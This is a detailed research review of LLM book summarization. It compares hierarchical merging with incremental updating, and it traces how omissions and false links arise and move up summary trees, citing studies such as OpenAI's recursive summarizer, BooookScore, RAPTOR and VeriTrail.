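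At least on these questions, using a smaller, weaker summarizer throughout the tree lowered scores more than the last merge did. At depth 1, the smaller model scored four points below the larger one, and the larger model's root summary still scored higher than the smaller model's longer text.

NarrativeQA probably understates the loss of small details, because its questions come from plot summaries and so cover events that someone had already thought worth including. *DTCRS*, which still lists these scores as a baseline in 2026, adds that the benchmark has few complex questions that require summarization and reasoning. GPT-3 also answered the questions extremely well without any summary, so it had probably learned many of the answers in training and may have put some of that knowledge into the summaries.

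A system that retrieved passages from the books themselves had already scored 32.0, and OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning of earlier work with better results. The retrieval system was built for answering questions, so information lost in the tree cannot account for all of the 11-point difference.

A smaller trial in an appendix helps explain why answers go missing. Wu and colleagues reran the tree with one of the questions in the instructions at every node. The model was told to answer the question if it could, and otherwise to summarize whatever seemed relevant. They then checked 100 root summaries by hand.

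| Instructions at each node | Answer correct | Partly correct, or possible to infer |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Ordinary summary | 10 | 12 |
| Summary with the question included | 29 | 8 |

The same kind of tree delivered nearly three times as many correct answers when every node received the question in advance. The ordinary tree had those answers available at its leaves but dropped them because nothing marked them as important. But when the question was given, the root only had to answer it, which is easier than writing a general summary. The sample is small, and the researchers marked the answers themselves. They also noticed that many NarrativeQA questions seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied, which would lower the scores in both rows.

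The project's best results on an automatic benchmark were on BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, where the larger model beat earlier systems by three to four points on ROUGE scores. These results do not test the root summaries. The references averaged about 1,167 tokens, far longer than a root summary, so Wu and colleagues submitted the depth-1 summaries instead.

### Why training on the whole tree did not help

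Training the model on the upper levels of the tree did not help, though it should have if those levels were adding errors. Readers rated whole-book summaries about equally whether the model had trained on the full tree or only on the first subtree. In the table above, the first-subtree model was slightly ahead, and on BookSum it led by 43.2 to 41.5 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

It is impressive that a model trained only on the opening chunks of books and a single merge could handle hundreds of pages and two more levels of the tree. But it is unclear why training directly on those levels added nothing. More training even seemed to hurt, since the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had decided to use the earlier model for their other results before they ran the whole-book evaluation.

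They suggest several reasons. The large model was expensive, so they did little to tune its training settings. The labels were also less reliable higher up the tree. Merges receive worse text than leaves do, and labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to read were less coherent. Bad leaf summaries therefore give the merge poor material and also make it harder for people to teach the model what a good merge looks like.

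Another suggested explanation is that full-tree reinforcement learning gave the model too little practice on leaves. Roughly nine in ten nodes in a typical tree are leaves, but leaf tasks made up only about a third of this training. Consistent with this, the best full-tree model was worse than the first-subtree model at the lower heights and better at the higher ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled in the finished summary.

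That explanation does not fit the final, worse model, whose ratings fell at every height. Wu and colleagues say they have no good hypothesis for the decline. They found no significant deterioration in the imitation-trained model or the reward model at the lower heights, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck in the training run. The failure is therefore weak evidence about trees in general, and shows only that this team could not remove the losses at the top by training this model.

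### A model that reads its own summaries

Another possible cause is a mismatch between the summaries the model learned from and those it later had to merge. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the general problem of an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's main example is a system that recommends articles and tries to predict what users will click. Its choices can change users' tastes or drive some users away, so that its users differ from those it learned about.

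In a summarization tree, retraining the model changes the text it has to merge. Suppose version A writes the leaf summaries that labelers and the model use in one round of training. The model learns to merge text with A's usual phrasing and mistakes, and this training turns it into version B. When B summarizes a new book, it also writes the leaf summaries, so it has to merge text that differs from what it was trained to merge. Another round of training on B's text produces version C, which has the same problem.

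Wu and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. At one point, reinforcement learning had led the model to begin too many summaries by stating that some character "reflects". A merging step trained on more varied text would then have received a series of summaries that opened this way. The researchers responded by starting each round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitation-trained model, so that such habits would not build up.

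The shift gets worse higher in the tree and later in the book, where more of the input comes from the model. At height 2, the model summarizes its summaries of its own summaries, so any oddity has had two chances to grow.

This is a different mechanism from an old error surviving a merge, and a tree could suffer from either without the other.

Further training on leaves usually led to better ratings at height 1, and this is the only observation that bears on the size of the effect. Better input probably does improve merges, but the same model summarized the leaves and merged the summaries, so practice on leaves may simply have made it a better summarizer.

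Bottom-up training was partly a response to this problem, since there is little point in training a model to merge summaries that will soon change. Wu and colleagues prepared their trees in advance with the initial model, and sometimes used older trees. For later work, they suggest building new trees during training, so that the model always trains on its current output. This would require more computation, and the reward model would have to score summaries unlike those it was trained on.

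Krueger and colleagues also worried that a system might learn to exploit the shift. In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and a deliberately bad guess about one makes the other easier to predict from then on. Learners given ordinary training did not exploit this, but many did when the researchers added an outer process that repeatedly copied the most successful learners. The equivalent in a tree would be a leaf that writes bland summaries because they are easy to merge. OpenAI rewarded each node separately, which ruled out that incentive and also any incentive to keep details that the root would need.

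### Moving the boundaries

The program split the books at gaps in the text where it could, such as repeated line breaks, but chose randomly among the possible boundaries. Wu and colleagues used this randomness to get three summaries of each book from each version of the model. Some versions ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same output for the same input. Even then, changing the boundaries produced significantly different summaries.

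A small shift at the bottom of the tree can affect much of what follows, because the first affected leaf's summary feeds into all later leaves and merges. Wu and colleagues do not report how much ratings varied between trees for the same book. If the ratings varied a lot, some of what looks like a model's poor judgment about importance comes from where the text happened to be split.

The summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* suggest that runs could differ greatly. The best model's highest-rated summary of the book begins with his election in 2008 and covers his health care law and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Labelers complained that another summary never mentioned his presidency.

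The mistaken marriage proposal in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice* probably has a similar origin. With a different chunk boundary, the request for a dance might have stayed with the context that explains it. But moving boundaries only changes which passages lose their context.

Labelers sometimes remembered text that the model could not see, because one person usually did all the tasks for the first leaves of a book in a row. Someone who remembered the ballroom would naturally write "dance" in a sample summary, even if the passage did not support it. Imitating such summaries could teach a model to guess. Wu and colleagues did not expect this to have affected their results, but they list the arrangement among their mistakes because it gave the people and the model different tasks.

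### Errors that reached the root

The paper includes one of the model's summaries for each rating from 2 to 6, and the low-rated ones contain mistakes that readers can spot without consulting the book. *In an Instant* is about a girl called Finn, who dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. Her best friend, Maureen, known as Mo, survives. In the model's summary, Mo dies in the crash but later appears at a wedding, where she notices that her mother is standing alone. The summary scored 2 overall and 1.5 for accuracy.

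The likely cause is that Finn narrates the story. Many chunks would contain "I" without her name, so the model had to infer who was speaking. Labelers reported that it sometimes gave the main character a minor character's name. A later merge then combined the death and the wedding, even though they were incompatible.

The summary of *Transcendent Kingdom*, which scored 3, makes the opposite mistake and turns one character into two. A brother called Buzz dies of a heroin overdose in the first paragraph, and someone called Nana dies the same way in the second. The human summary has one brother, Nana, and one death. Repeating the death also takes up space, so this kind of error causes omissions as well.

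In a summary of the first Harry Potter book, Harry's parents die in a car crash, which is a lie that his aunt and uncle tell him and that the novel soon corrects. A leaf summary that covered only the opening could reasonably report the crash as fact. Another leaf must have covered the correction, but the root summary still repeats the lie. GPT-3 had learned the Harry Potter stories well in training. Even when the researchers replaced the characters' names in the text, the model changed "you-know-who" back to Voldemort. A model can therefore add knowledge from training where it is unwanted, yet fail to use it to correct a mistake.

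OpenAI also published complete trees for some older books, so readers can trace a summary back to its source. The compression ratios below use the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet* from Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*.

| Level | Pieces of text | Total words | Compression ratio |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| The play | 72 chunks | 25,433 | |
| Leaves | 72 summaries | 5,809 | 4.4 |
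| Height 1 | 7 summaries | 692 | 8.4 |
| Root | 1 summary | 116 | 6.0 |

Summaries low in the tree stay close to the dialogue. Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* quotes one of about a hundred words that follows the balcony scene's conversation almost line by line. It already contains a misreading. Juliet asks whether he is Romeo and a Montague, and in the summary he replies that he is neither. In the play he offers to be neither if she dislikes either, a condition the summary leaves out.

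The root summary contains a much worse mistake in its account of the ending, which Panofind's *Summary of Documents* quotes: "Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave." Romeo believes Juliet is already dead and buys the poison for himself. The poison, Juliet and the grave all belong in the scene, so the error is a false link between them. The sentence takes up 9 of the summary's 116 words.

The wording of the play suggests where it came from. In Oregon State University's edition, Romeo ends the scene by telling the poison to come with him "To Juliet's grave, for there must I use thee." The line doesn't identify who will drink it. Romeo makes his intention clear about fifty lines earlier, when he says that he will lie with Juliet that night. The average chunk was about 350 words, so a boundary could easily have separated the two speeches.

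Either the mistaken claim that Romeo meant to kill Juliet was in the leaf summary and survived two merges, or the leaf summary included only that he bought poison and left for her grave, and a merge introduced the mistake. In either case, the model had a good opportunity to correct it. Each node at height 1 covered about ten leaves, or roughly the length of the last act, so the input for merging the poison scene probably also included a summary of Romeo drinking the poison. The play was also in GPT-3's training data, as OpenAI notes of all its published samples, but this did not prevent the error.

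Panofind quotes a second error from the same root summary, in which Capulet invites Romeo "and his love, Juliet" to a feast where Romeo then sees Juliet and falls in love with her. Romeo loves Rosaline at that point in the play. A leaf summary may have mentioned Romeo's love without naming her, and the model may have filled in the most famous name at a higher node. Each statement would look reasonable to someone checking it against a passage about Romeo in love. The error becomes obvious only when the two statements appear together, as they do at the root.

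## Hierarchical merging and incremental updating compared

OpenAI's readers rated only summaries made with trees, so their ratings don't show whether another way of dividing a book would have lost less information. When Chang and colleagues compared hierarchical merging with incremental updating on whole books, merging led to fewer errors of almost every kind they counted, despite the apparent advantage of updating, in which the model reads each chunk with a summary of the story so far. However, they counted only errors that a reader could notice without opening the book, and later comparisons on other material have favored merging in some cases and updating in others.

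### How readers marked the errors

Chang and colleagues needed books whose summaries GPT-4 had not been trained on, because GPT-4 could complete several reference summaries from BookSum from memory when given their first words. They bought 100 books published within the previous year, for which they could find reviews online but no summaries. The collection mixed fiction with nonfiction and included novels that jump in time or switch between narrators.

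GPT-4 summarized each book by both methods, using chunks of 4,096 tokens and limiting summaries to 1,200 tokens. Four experienced proofreaders each checked the summaries of 25 books. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, spending around half an hour per summary. They marked 1,193 errors, 840 under incremental updating and 353 under hierarchical merging. The researchers sorted the errors into eight types.

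| Error type | What confused the reader | Updating, per 100 sentences | Merging, per 100 sentences |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Entity omission | A person, place or thing appears without needed context | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event appears without key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing or unclear | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
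| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail contributes nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Spelling, grammar or wording is at fault | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The raw totals exaggerate the difference because the incremental summaries had more sentences. They had 2.4 times as many errors as the merged summaries, but only 1.7 times as many per sentence (21.9 against 12.7 per 100 sentences). If nearly every mark falls under one of the eight types, these rates imply about 38 sentences per incremental summary and 28 per merged one.

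Incremental updating produced 9.2 more errors per 100 sentences than hierarchical merging, and the three omission types account for 7.1 of them. Each omission type was roughly twice as common under updating. All other error types together come to 7.6 per 100 sentences under updating and 5.5 under merging.

Inconsistency was the only error type more common under merging, and the difference is too small to mean much, since the rates correspond to only about 30 or 40 marks for each method. Still, one would expect this error from a tree, because two leaf summaries, each written without the other's text, can describe the same person in incompatible ways. This probably happened when OpenAI's model split the brother in *Transcendent Kingdom* into Buzz and Nana. In one summary from the new study, a man called Proctor "marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia". The annotator had understood Cynthia to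 be the brothers' mother, and asked how a mother and son could marry.

### Replacing the readers with GPT-4

Human marking cost $3,000 for one model and one chunk size, so Chang and colleagues built an automatic version called BooookScore. GPT-4 receives the whole summary and each of its sentences, one at a time, along with definitions of the eight errors and 42 annotated example sentences. For each sentence, it either reports no confusion or writes a question and names the error type. The score is the percentage of sentences with no error.

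To validate the score, the researchers mixed GPT-4's marks with the human ones and showed them to the same four annotators, who judged marks only on books they had not annotated themselves. The annotators agreed at least partly with 79.7% of the human marks and 78.2% of GPT-4's. Human and GPT-4 marks also gave similar overall scores, at 82.1 and 82.4 respectively for updating and 89.4 and 90.8 for merging.

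These percentages measure precision, the share of marks that a second reader accepts. Nobody measured recall, the share of confusing passages that got a mark, because that would require a complete list of them. GPT-4 labelled more errors as omissions than people did, and fewer as duplications or language errors. The score therefore seems reliable for ranking methods by overall coherence, but less reliable for identifying the kinds of errors a method makes.

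### What a reader without the book misses

The annotators read only the summaries, so they could mark an omission only where it caused confusion. Mentioning a character without explaining who they were counted as an error, but leaving the character out entirely did not. This may favour merging, because a method that keeps more minor characters and events will collect more omission errors even if it explains each one equally well.

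The annotators' preferences suggest that this happened. In a second trial, they compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries without knowing which method had produced each summary.

| Question | Preferred updating | Preferred merging | Tie |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Structure and pacing | 35 | 59 | 6 |
| Logic and clarity | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Overall | 44 | 54 | 2 |

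Incremental updating has a very large advantage in detail, while the overall preference for merging is weak. If the annotators had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 54 to 44 would occur more than a third of the time. Chang and colleagues also found that these preferences did not correlate with BooookScore. Some annotators chose the more detailed summary despite its lower coherence.

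The preference for detail is limited evidence of quality, because an annotator without the book cannot tell whether a detail is important, or even true. Only someone who had read the whole book could judge whether the incremental summaries used their extra detail well.

False statements are a larger problem, because a fluent one doesn't confuse the reader. In summarizing Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of the character Hari. GPT-4 gave his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. An attentive annotator might mark GPT-4's contradiction but would have no reason to question Claude 2's version, so the scoring can penalize a partly correct account more than a consistently wrong one.

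Chang and colleagues found false statements in summaries from every configuration they examined. Developers have nevertheless relied on their comparison of the two methods where accuracy matters. *CourtPressGER* (2025), which uses models to write press releases about German court decisions, adopted merging for models with short context windows because updating can make long summaries less coherent. Coherence is useful in a press release about a ruling, but describing the ruling accurately matters more.

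### Harder instructions or more rewriting

Updating's lower coherence has two possible explanations. Chang and colleagues favour the first, that update instructions are harder to follow than merge instructions. The second is that the running summary is rewritten many more times than a merged one, so coherence could suffer even if each update is no harder than a merge. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which proposes merging retrieved passages in a tree, relies on the second explanation, because every rewrite carries some risk of losing or inventing information and a chain rewrites its earliest material the most.

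BooookScore results for other models bear on both explanations. These summaries had a limit of 900 tokens.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Merging | Updating | Merging's lead |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 | 17.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 | 12.5 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 | −0.6 |

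Weaker models generally lost more by updating, as one would expect if the instructions were the problem. The weakest, a version of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, scored 72.4 with merging but could not do incremental updating. It copied text from the chunks until it hit the length limit, and then did not follow the instruction to compress. But Claude 2, which had the best merging score, lost almost twice as much as GPT-4.

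The two rows for Claude 2 are the best evidence that repeated updating lowers the score. A book of average length in this collection needs 92 updates with chunks of 2,048 tokens, but only two with chunks of 88,000 tokens. The instructions are the same, and each update is arguably harder with the larger chunks because the model has far more new text to choose from. Yet the score for updating rose by 12.3 points, and merging's lead disappeared. The merging score barely changed, probably because even the tree with small chunks put each passage through only a few nodes.

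A chunk of 88,000 tokens also lets the model read nearly half of an average book directly, so the improvement may come partly from better reading. The higher score also did not mean that the summaries covered the books well. With large chunks, Claude 2 left out the first generation's entire story in *A History of Burning* and concentrated on the end. Under the protocol, annotators would count this omission as an error only if it made something else confusing.

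A smaller test points the same way. On science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words, GPT-4's summaries scored 14.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries, when it read each story whole. With updating, they scored 13.7 with 512-token chunks and 13.2 with 256-token chunks. However, Chang and colleagues themselves consider such scores a poor guide to how people judge modern summaries.

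GPT-4 scored 82.4 on books with 4,096-token chunks, almost exactly the same as with 2,048-token chunks, even though the larger chunks halved the number of updates. The two runs are not strictly comparable, because the summaries could also be a third longer with the larger chunks. But if repeated updating alone were lowering the score, halving the updates should have brought at least some improvement.

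*MaxIM* gives better evidence of how much each update matters. Its training method more than doubled the summarizer's score on questions about scientific papers, with the same number of updates and the same length limit. The answering model declined to answer 32% of the questions when it used the trained model's summaries, compared with 68% when it used the untrained model's. GPT-4.1 also rated how well each update preserved the earlier summary while adding new material, and the average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.6 out of 10. With a summary limit of 100 tokens, the trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained model did with a limit of 500.

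The untrained model therefore lost a great deal through poor choices that could have been avoided even with 25 updates. But *MaxIM* measured whether questions could be answered from the summaries. It did not measure coherence or test hierarchical merging.

Both explanations are probably right, because the damage depends on how much each update loses and how many updates there are. A developer could reduce it by training the model to update better or by using larger chunks. To separate the two causes, an experiment would need to have a model rewrite a summary many times without adding new chunks, so that only the repetition could cause damage.

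Updating also cost more than merging, because the model has to reread and rewrite the running summary for every chunk. Summarizing the 100 books in 4,096-token chunks cost about $787 with updating and $580 with merging.

### Characters, news and questions about novels

Later studies compared the two methods against reference material, which avoids the main weakness of the coherence scores. Their results are less favourable to merging than BooookScore suggests.

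In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues had nine models read 126 recent novels in chunks of 3,000 tokens and write a profile of each main character. Another model scored these profiles from 1 to 5 by comparing them with profiles based on literary experts' analyses. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest summarizer, merging scored higher on average (3.72 against 3.60), but updating scored higher on the events of the character's life (3.58 against 3.36). This resembles the trade-off between coherence and detail, but the pattern does not hold for the models as a group, because updating scored higher on events for only four of the nine.

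Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the profiles were useful. They asked a model 445 multiple-choice questions about why characters made particular decisions.

| Profile supplied | Correct answers |
| --- | ---: |
| None | 40.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, merging | 53.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, updating | 57.8% |
| Based on experts' analyses | 63.1% |

The profile with the lower average score was more useful for answering the questions, apparently because of its events. Removing events from the incremental profile lowered accuracy by about nine points, while removing any other single part lowered it by less than one. The questions depended mostly on events, but events count for only a quarter of the average score, which also covers personality, relationships and so on. But across all nine models, neither method was consistently better on the questions.

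In news summarization, which method scores higher depends on the material. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, gave four open-weight models large collections of documents and estimated how many of the facts in each summary matched a reference summary. The models either read one document at a time (updating) or summarized every document and then combined the summaries (merging). The scores below are averages over the four models, and higher is better. "Retrieval" means a program first selected the documents most relevant to the request, up to 32,000 tokens.

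| Collection | Documents per summary | Merging | Updating | Whole text | Retrieval |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| SummHay | 100 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| Background | 186 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| WCEP | 76 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 30.0 | 29.5 |

SummHay consists of synthetic news and conversations that contain known insights, and each summary has to answer a question. Background summaries cover the history of a news event before a given day. WCEP summaries take a sentence or two to describe a current event that many articles report in similar terms. Updating was clearly better on SummHay. Merging was better on WCEP and, for two of the four models, on Background.

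The number of updates does not explain this pattern, since updating did better with 100 documents but worse with 76 and 186. Summary length does not fully explain it either. On SummHay, Jamba-1.5-Mini's summaries averaged 211 words when merging and 145 when updating, yet the merged summaries matched fewer of the reference facts.

Pratapa also judged summaries of 62 SummHay collections by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one. Of the four summaries of each collection, he rated the merged one worst 44 times and the incremental one 21 times. Merged summaries grew more abstract at each level and often lost names and numbers, which fits the low marks Chang's annotators gave them for detail. In the incremental summaries, the model would include an important fact, then drop it while processing less important documents.

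To find where facts were lost, Pratapa and Mitamura also scored the intermediate summaries. The best intermediate summary usually contained more of the reference facts than the final one, and more than a summary written from the whole text. This result overstates what the methods could achieve, because the best intermediate summary was chosen by comparing each one with the reference, which a working system doesn't have. Among dozens of summaries of similar length, some will also match the reference unusually well by luck.

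Packing up to 32,000 tokens of summaries into each merge instead of 4,096 again produced only minimal improvement.

*BookAsSumQA* comes closest to showing a consistent advantage for merging. Two models wrote 300-token summaries of 30 older novels, with each summary focused on a genre such as mystery or romance, and GPT-4o-mini used the summaries to answer questions about the plots. Merging scored higher than incremental updating for both models on every measure, but by small margins. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, the ROUGE-1 scores for overlap with the correct answers were as follows:

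| Length of novel | Merging | Updating | Merging's lead |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Under 20,000 words | 25.66 | 24.81 | 0.85 |
| 90,000 to 110,000 words | 21.95 | 21.68 | 0.27 |
| Over 200,000 words | 20.50 | 19.88 | 0.62 |

Merging's lead does not grow with the length of the book here, although it should if repeated updating steadily degraded the summaries. But this test might miss such an effect because the novels are famous and out of copyright, so a model may answer some questions from memory whatever the summary contains. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that for some well-known books, models wrote better-scoring summaries from memory than when given the full text.

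### Reading the whole text instead

The more important comparison today is with a model that reads everything at once. In the news tests, reading the whole text scored higher than both merging and updating for every model on every collection. Yuan and colleagues found similar results on 47 novels short enough for GPT-4-Turbo to read whole. Profiles averaged 3.95 with a single reading, 3.69 with merging and 3.62 with updating, and the single reading scored highest on all four parts.

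On the questions about motives, the incremental profiles of those 47 novels led to 61.1% correct answers and the single-reading profiles to 56.8%. The percentages imply about 162 questions, so the difference is only seven answers.

*Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) tested more recent but small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on conversations. The models had to summarize about the last five minutes of a long chat. Such passages often depend on earlier messages. For instance, someone might write "let's go with her plan" when the plan came up weeks ago. The models received the recent messages plus a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, built from a history of up to 160,000 tokens. Min and Song then checked how often the memory contained the information needed from earlier messages.

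| Memory | Missing information present |
| --- | ---: |
| Merged summary of the history | 32% |
| Incremental summary of the history | 36% |
| The most recent earlier messages, word for word | 41% |
| Messages retrieved to fill specific gaps | 70% |
| Full history, with no 1,024-token limit | 84% |

Both kinds of summary did worse than keeping the latest 1,024 tokens of earlier chat. The summarizer was poor at predicting what the next passage would refer to with either method. Incremental updating's small advantage over merging came from references to people and things and from causal or logical connections. The incremental summary contained the missing information for 25% of the causal or logical connections, compared with 16% for the merged summary. Merging may have lost more of these connections because it separates messages before the model can identify how they relate.

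Min and Song also had a model rate the accuracy of the final summaries, which the BooookScore comparison did not do. With recent messages as memory, the ratings were 0.88 to 0.90 out of 1. They fell to 0.74 or 0.75 with an incremental summary and 0.71 to 0.73 with a merged one. Both methods evidently introduced false statements or led the model to make them, and the difference between the two was small. It is uncertain whether this carries over to novels or larger models.

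The full history contained the most information but produced the worst summaries of the recent chat. With histories of more than 64,000 tokens, the models covered 13% of the important points in the passage to be summarized, compared with about 70% for the other methods. They apparently failed to distinguish that passage from the rest of the text.

Updating can also do about as well as rereading the full source when the task suits it. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommendation system that keeps a written profile of each user's interests. For 1,000 users, adding new activity to the existing profile matched a fixed reference slightly better (0.187) than regenerating the profile from the full history (0.182), on a measure that combines precision and recall. Both profiles recovered only about 11% of the reference, so they were about equally incomplete. But a list of interests has no plot, so the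 system can add "cycling" without working out how it relates to the other interests.

For novels, frontier models no longer need either method. *Attention Flows* (2026) used nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to summarize 150 novels, and their context windows were large enough for the longest, at 488,101 tokens. None of the comparisons above tests merging, updating and a single reading on models of that class, so it is unknown how much dividing a novel now worsens the summary. The older results probably understate the advantage of a single reading, since the ability to use long contexts well is among those that have improved most.

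Larger context windows also affect the choice of method for texts that still don't fit in them. An archive of three million tokens, read in chunks of 500,000, needs only five updates. After two updates, Claude 2's incremental summaries were as coherent as its merged ones. With so few steps, the choice of method may matter less than whether the model picks out what is important in each chunk. Claude 2 failed to do this when it left out a whole generation of the family.

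## Whether invented facts and false links climb the tree

To find out where a finished summary's false statements came from, researchers have to keep the intermediate summaries and trace individual claims through them. One group started from errors low in the tree and found none of them higher up. Another started from errors in finished summaries and traced about two thirds of them to lower levels. The two results are compatible because very little of a leaf summary's content, true or false, reaches the root. Errors that do reach the root's input seem about as likely as the rest of that input to appear in the finished summary.

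### How a false link forms

A false link often begins when an input mentions two names without stating how they are related. The summary has to be short and fluent, so the model covers both names in one phrase, and that phrase adds a relation.

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an invented fact. Its system builds trees of summaries, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, to help a model find material that answers a question. One node received excerpts from an adventure story that mention two women, Ajor and Co-Tan. Its summary introduced "Ajor, Co-Tan's sister", but the researchers judged that the excerpts neither state nor imply this.

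The model may have misread ambiguous dialogue instead of inventing the relation. In the excerpts, one speaker tells Co-Tan that "your father will not permit it—Jor, my father", which sounds as if the two share a father. One could even argue that the line supports the relation, so such errors are hard to judge as well as to spot. The paper's own explanation contains a similar slip, referring to "Jr. Ajor" because the previous sentence of the summary ends with the name Bowen J. Tyler, Jr.

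The design of these trees may make false links more likely. Sarthi and colleagues group passages by similarity of content rather than order in the text, so a node can receive passages from distant parts of a book. This brings together what the book says about a subject, but it can also combine passages about two people who never meet. Each original chunk was only about 100 tokens long, so each name came with little context.

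The node above then receives "Ajor, Co-Tan's sister" with no indication that a model added the relationship. The phrase is short, helps identify a character and probably doesn't contradict the neighbouring summaries, so a merge that keeps Ajor is unlikely to remove it.

A relation that is true of one person in a list can also spread to the others. Ou and Lapata print several summaries of Lucy Score's novel *Things We Hide from the Light*, about a police chief called Nash Morgan. In one, Nash arrives at a party with "his brothers, Knox, Nolan, and Lucian". Only Knox is his brother. Nolan is a US marshal assigned to watch over Nash, and Lucian is a friend.

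Errors that distort what is in the text seem to be more common than facts brought in from outside. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 false statements in summaries by the more capable models it tested. Only 17 introduced outside material, and one small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of those. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for marking errors in summaries of conversations, also lists "Wrong Linking" separately from material from outside the conversation.

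### Following errors upward

Sarthi and colleagues sampled 150 nodes from the trees of 40 stories and checked them by hand. Six nodes, or 4%, contained a hallucination. The researchers found none of the false claims in the nodes above.

Six errors are too few to show that errors rarely pass to the next node. If each false claim had a 39% chance of passing, there would be a 5% chance that none of the six did. At the 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with any rate up to about 39%.

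A more natural guess is 28%, because summaries averaged 0.28 times the length of their inputs, and a merge that picked claims at random would keep roughly that share of them. At that rate, there is about a 14% chance that none of the six would survive (0.72⁶). The inspection therefore can't show whether the tree filters out errors or drops them at the same rate as other claims.

The evidence is weaker still if some of the six nodes had nothing above them. Sarthi and colleagues break down results by layer for four stories, and two of those trees had only one layer of summaries, so an error in them could not spread to a higher summary. If only three of the six errors had a node above them, the upper bound would rise from 39% to 63%.

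The 4% figure may also exclude inherited errors. The annotators compared each summary only with its direct input, so they would not have marked an error when a node accurately repeated a child's mistake. Only the separate review of higher nodes could have revealed it, and that review started from the six errors already found.

In this system, a false claim can do harm without reaching the root, because the program searches all layers of the tree at once and passes the best matches to the model that answers the question. Depending on the dataset and search method, between 18% and 57% of those matches were summaries rather than original text. Sarthi and colleagues saw no discernible effect of hallucinations on the answers, but they do not describe a test with the false claims corrected. With errors in so few nodes, any effect would have been small and hard to detect.

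### Tracing false claims down from the root

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) built summarization trees for 22 novels and other books from 2023 and 2024 and stored every intermediate summary. The books averaged 118,000 tokens. The leaf summaries came from an earlier study, and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the merged summaries. Each tree had two to six merged summaries at height 1 and a root at height 2.

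The 22 final summaries contained 734 separate claims. The researchers labelled these by hand or matched them to claims that readers of the books had already judged. The books did not fully support 14% of the claims, which is four or five per summary. GPT-4 (14%) did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo (12%).

To trace an error to its source, a program takes a claim from the final summary and has a model look for supporting sentences in the summaries that were merged into the root. If the model finds support, the program repeats the search one level down, and eventually in the book itself. The error probably entered at the lowest level where the claim still had support. For example, suppose the claim that Ajor is Co-Tan's sister appears in the root and in one of the summaries merged into it. If the leaf summaries below mention both women but not the relation, the merge at height 1 probably introduced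 the error.

| Where the false claim entered | Share of traced claims | Merges it survived |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Leaf summary | 20% | 2 |
| Merge at height 1 | 47% | 1 |
| Root | 32% | 0 |

About two thirds of the traced claims were therefore already false in the root's input and remained in its output, which is direct evidence that errors move up the tree. A fifth of the traced claims had survived two merges.

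This does not mean that most errors climb. Sarthi and colleagues examined how often a low-level error reaches the next level, while this study examined where the errors at the top came from. The results can differ greatly because a tree has many more leaves than merges.

A book of average length in this collection has about 58 chunks, and the average tree had 2.7 merges at height 1. If every node adds the same number of false claims, the percentages in the table give a rough estimate that a false claim made at height 1 had about a 54% chance of reaching the final summary, while one made in a leaf had about a 1% chance. If errors in other trees are anywhere near as unlikely to climb, finding none out of six is unsurprising.

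True claims probably survive at about the same rate as false ones. If all summaries were equally long, the root would have room for about 37% of what the summaries at height 1 contained, and for under 2% of what the leaves contained. These figures are close to the estimates for false claims, which suggests that merging neither filters out errors nor favours them much. This is roughly the middle case in the earlier model of false claims, in which the total grows by a steady amount with each level.

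The assumption of equal error rates may well be wrong. If merges at height 1 add twice as many false claims as the root does, the estimate of 54% falls to 27%. The study cannot test this assumption because it traced only claims that appeared in final summaries, so it missed errors that were dropped before then.

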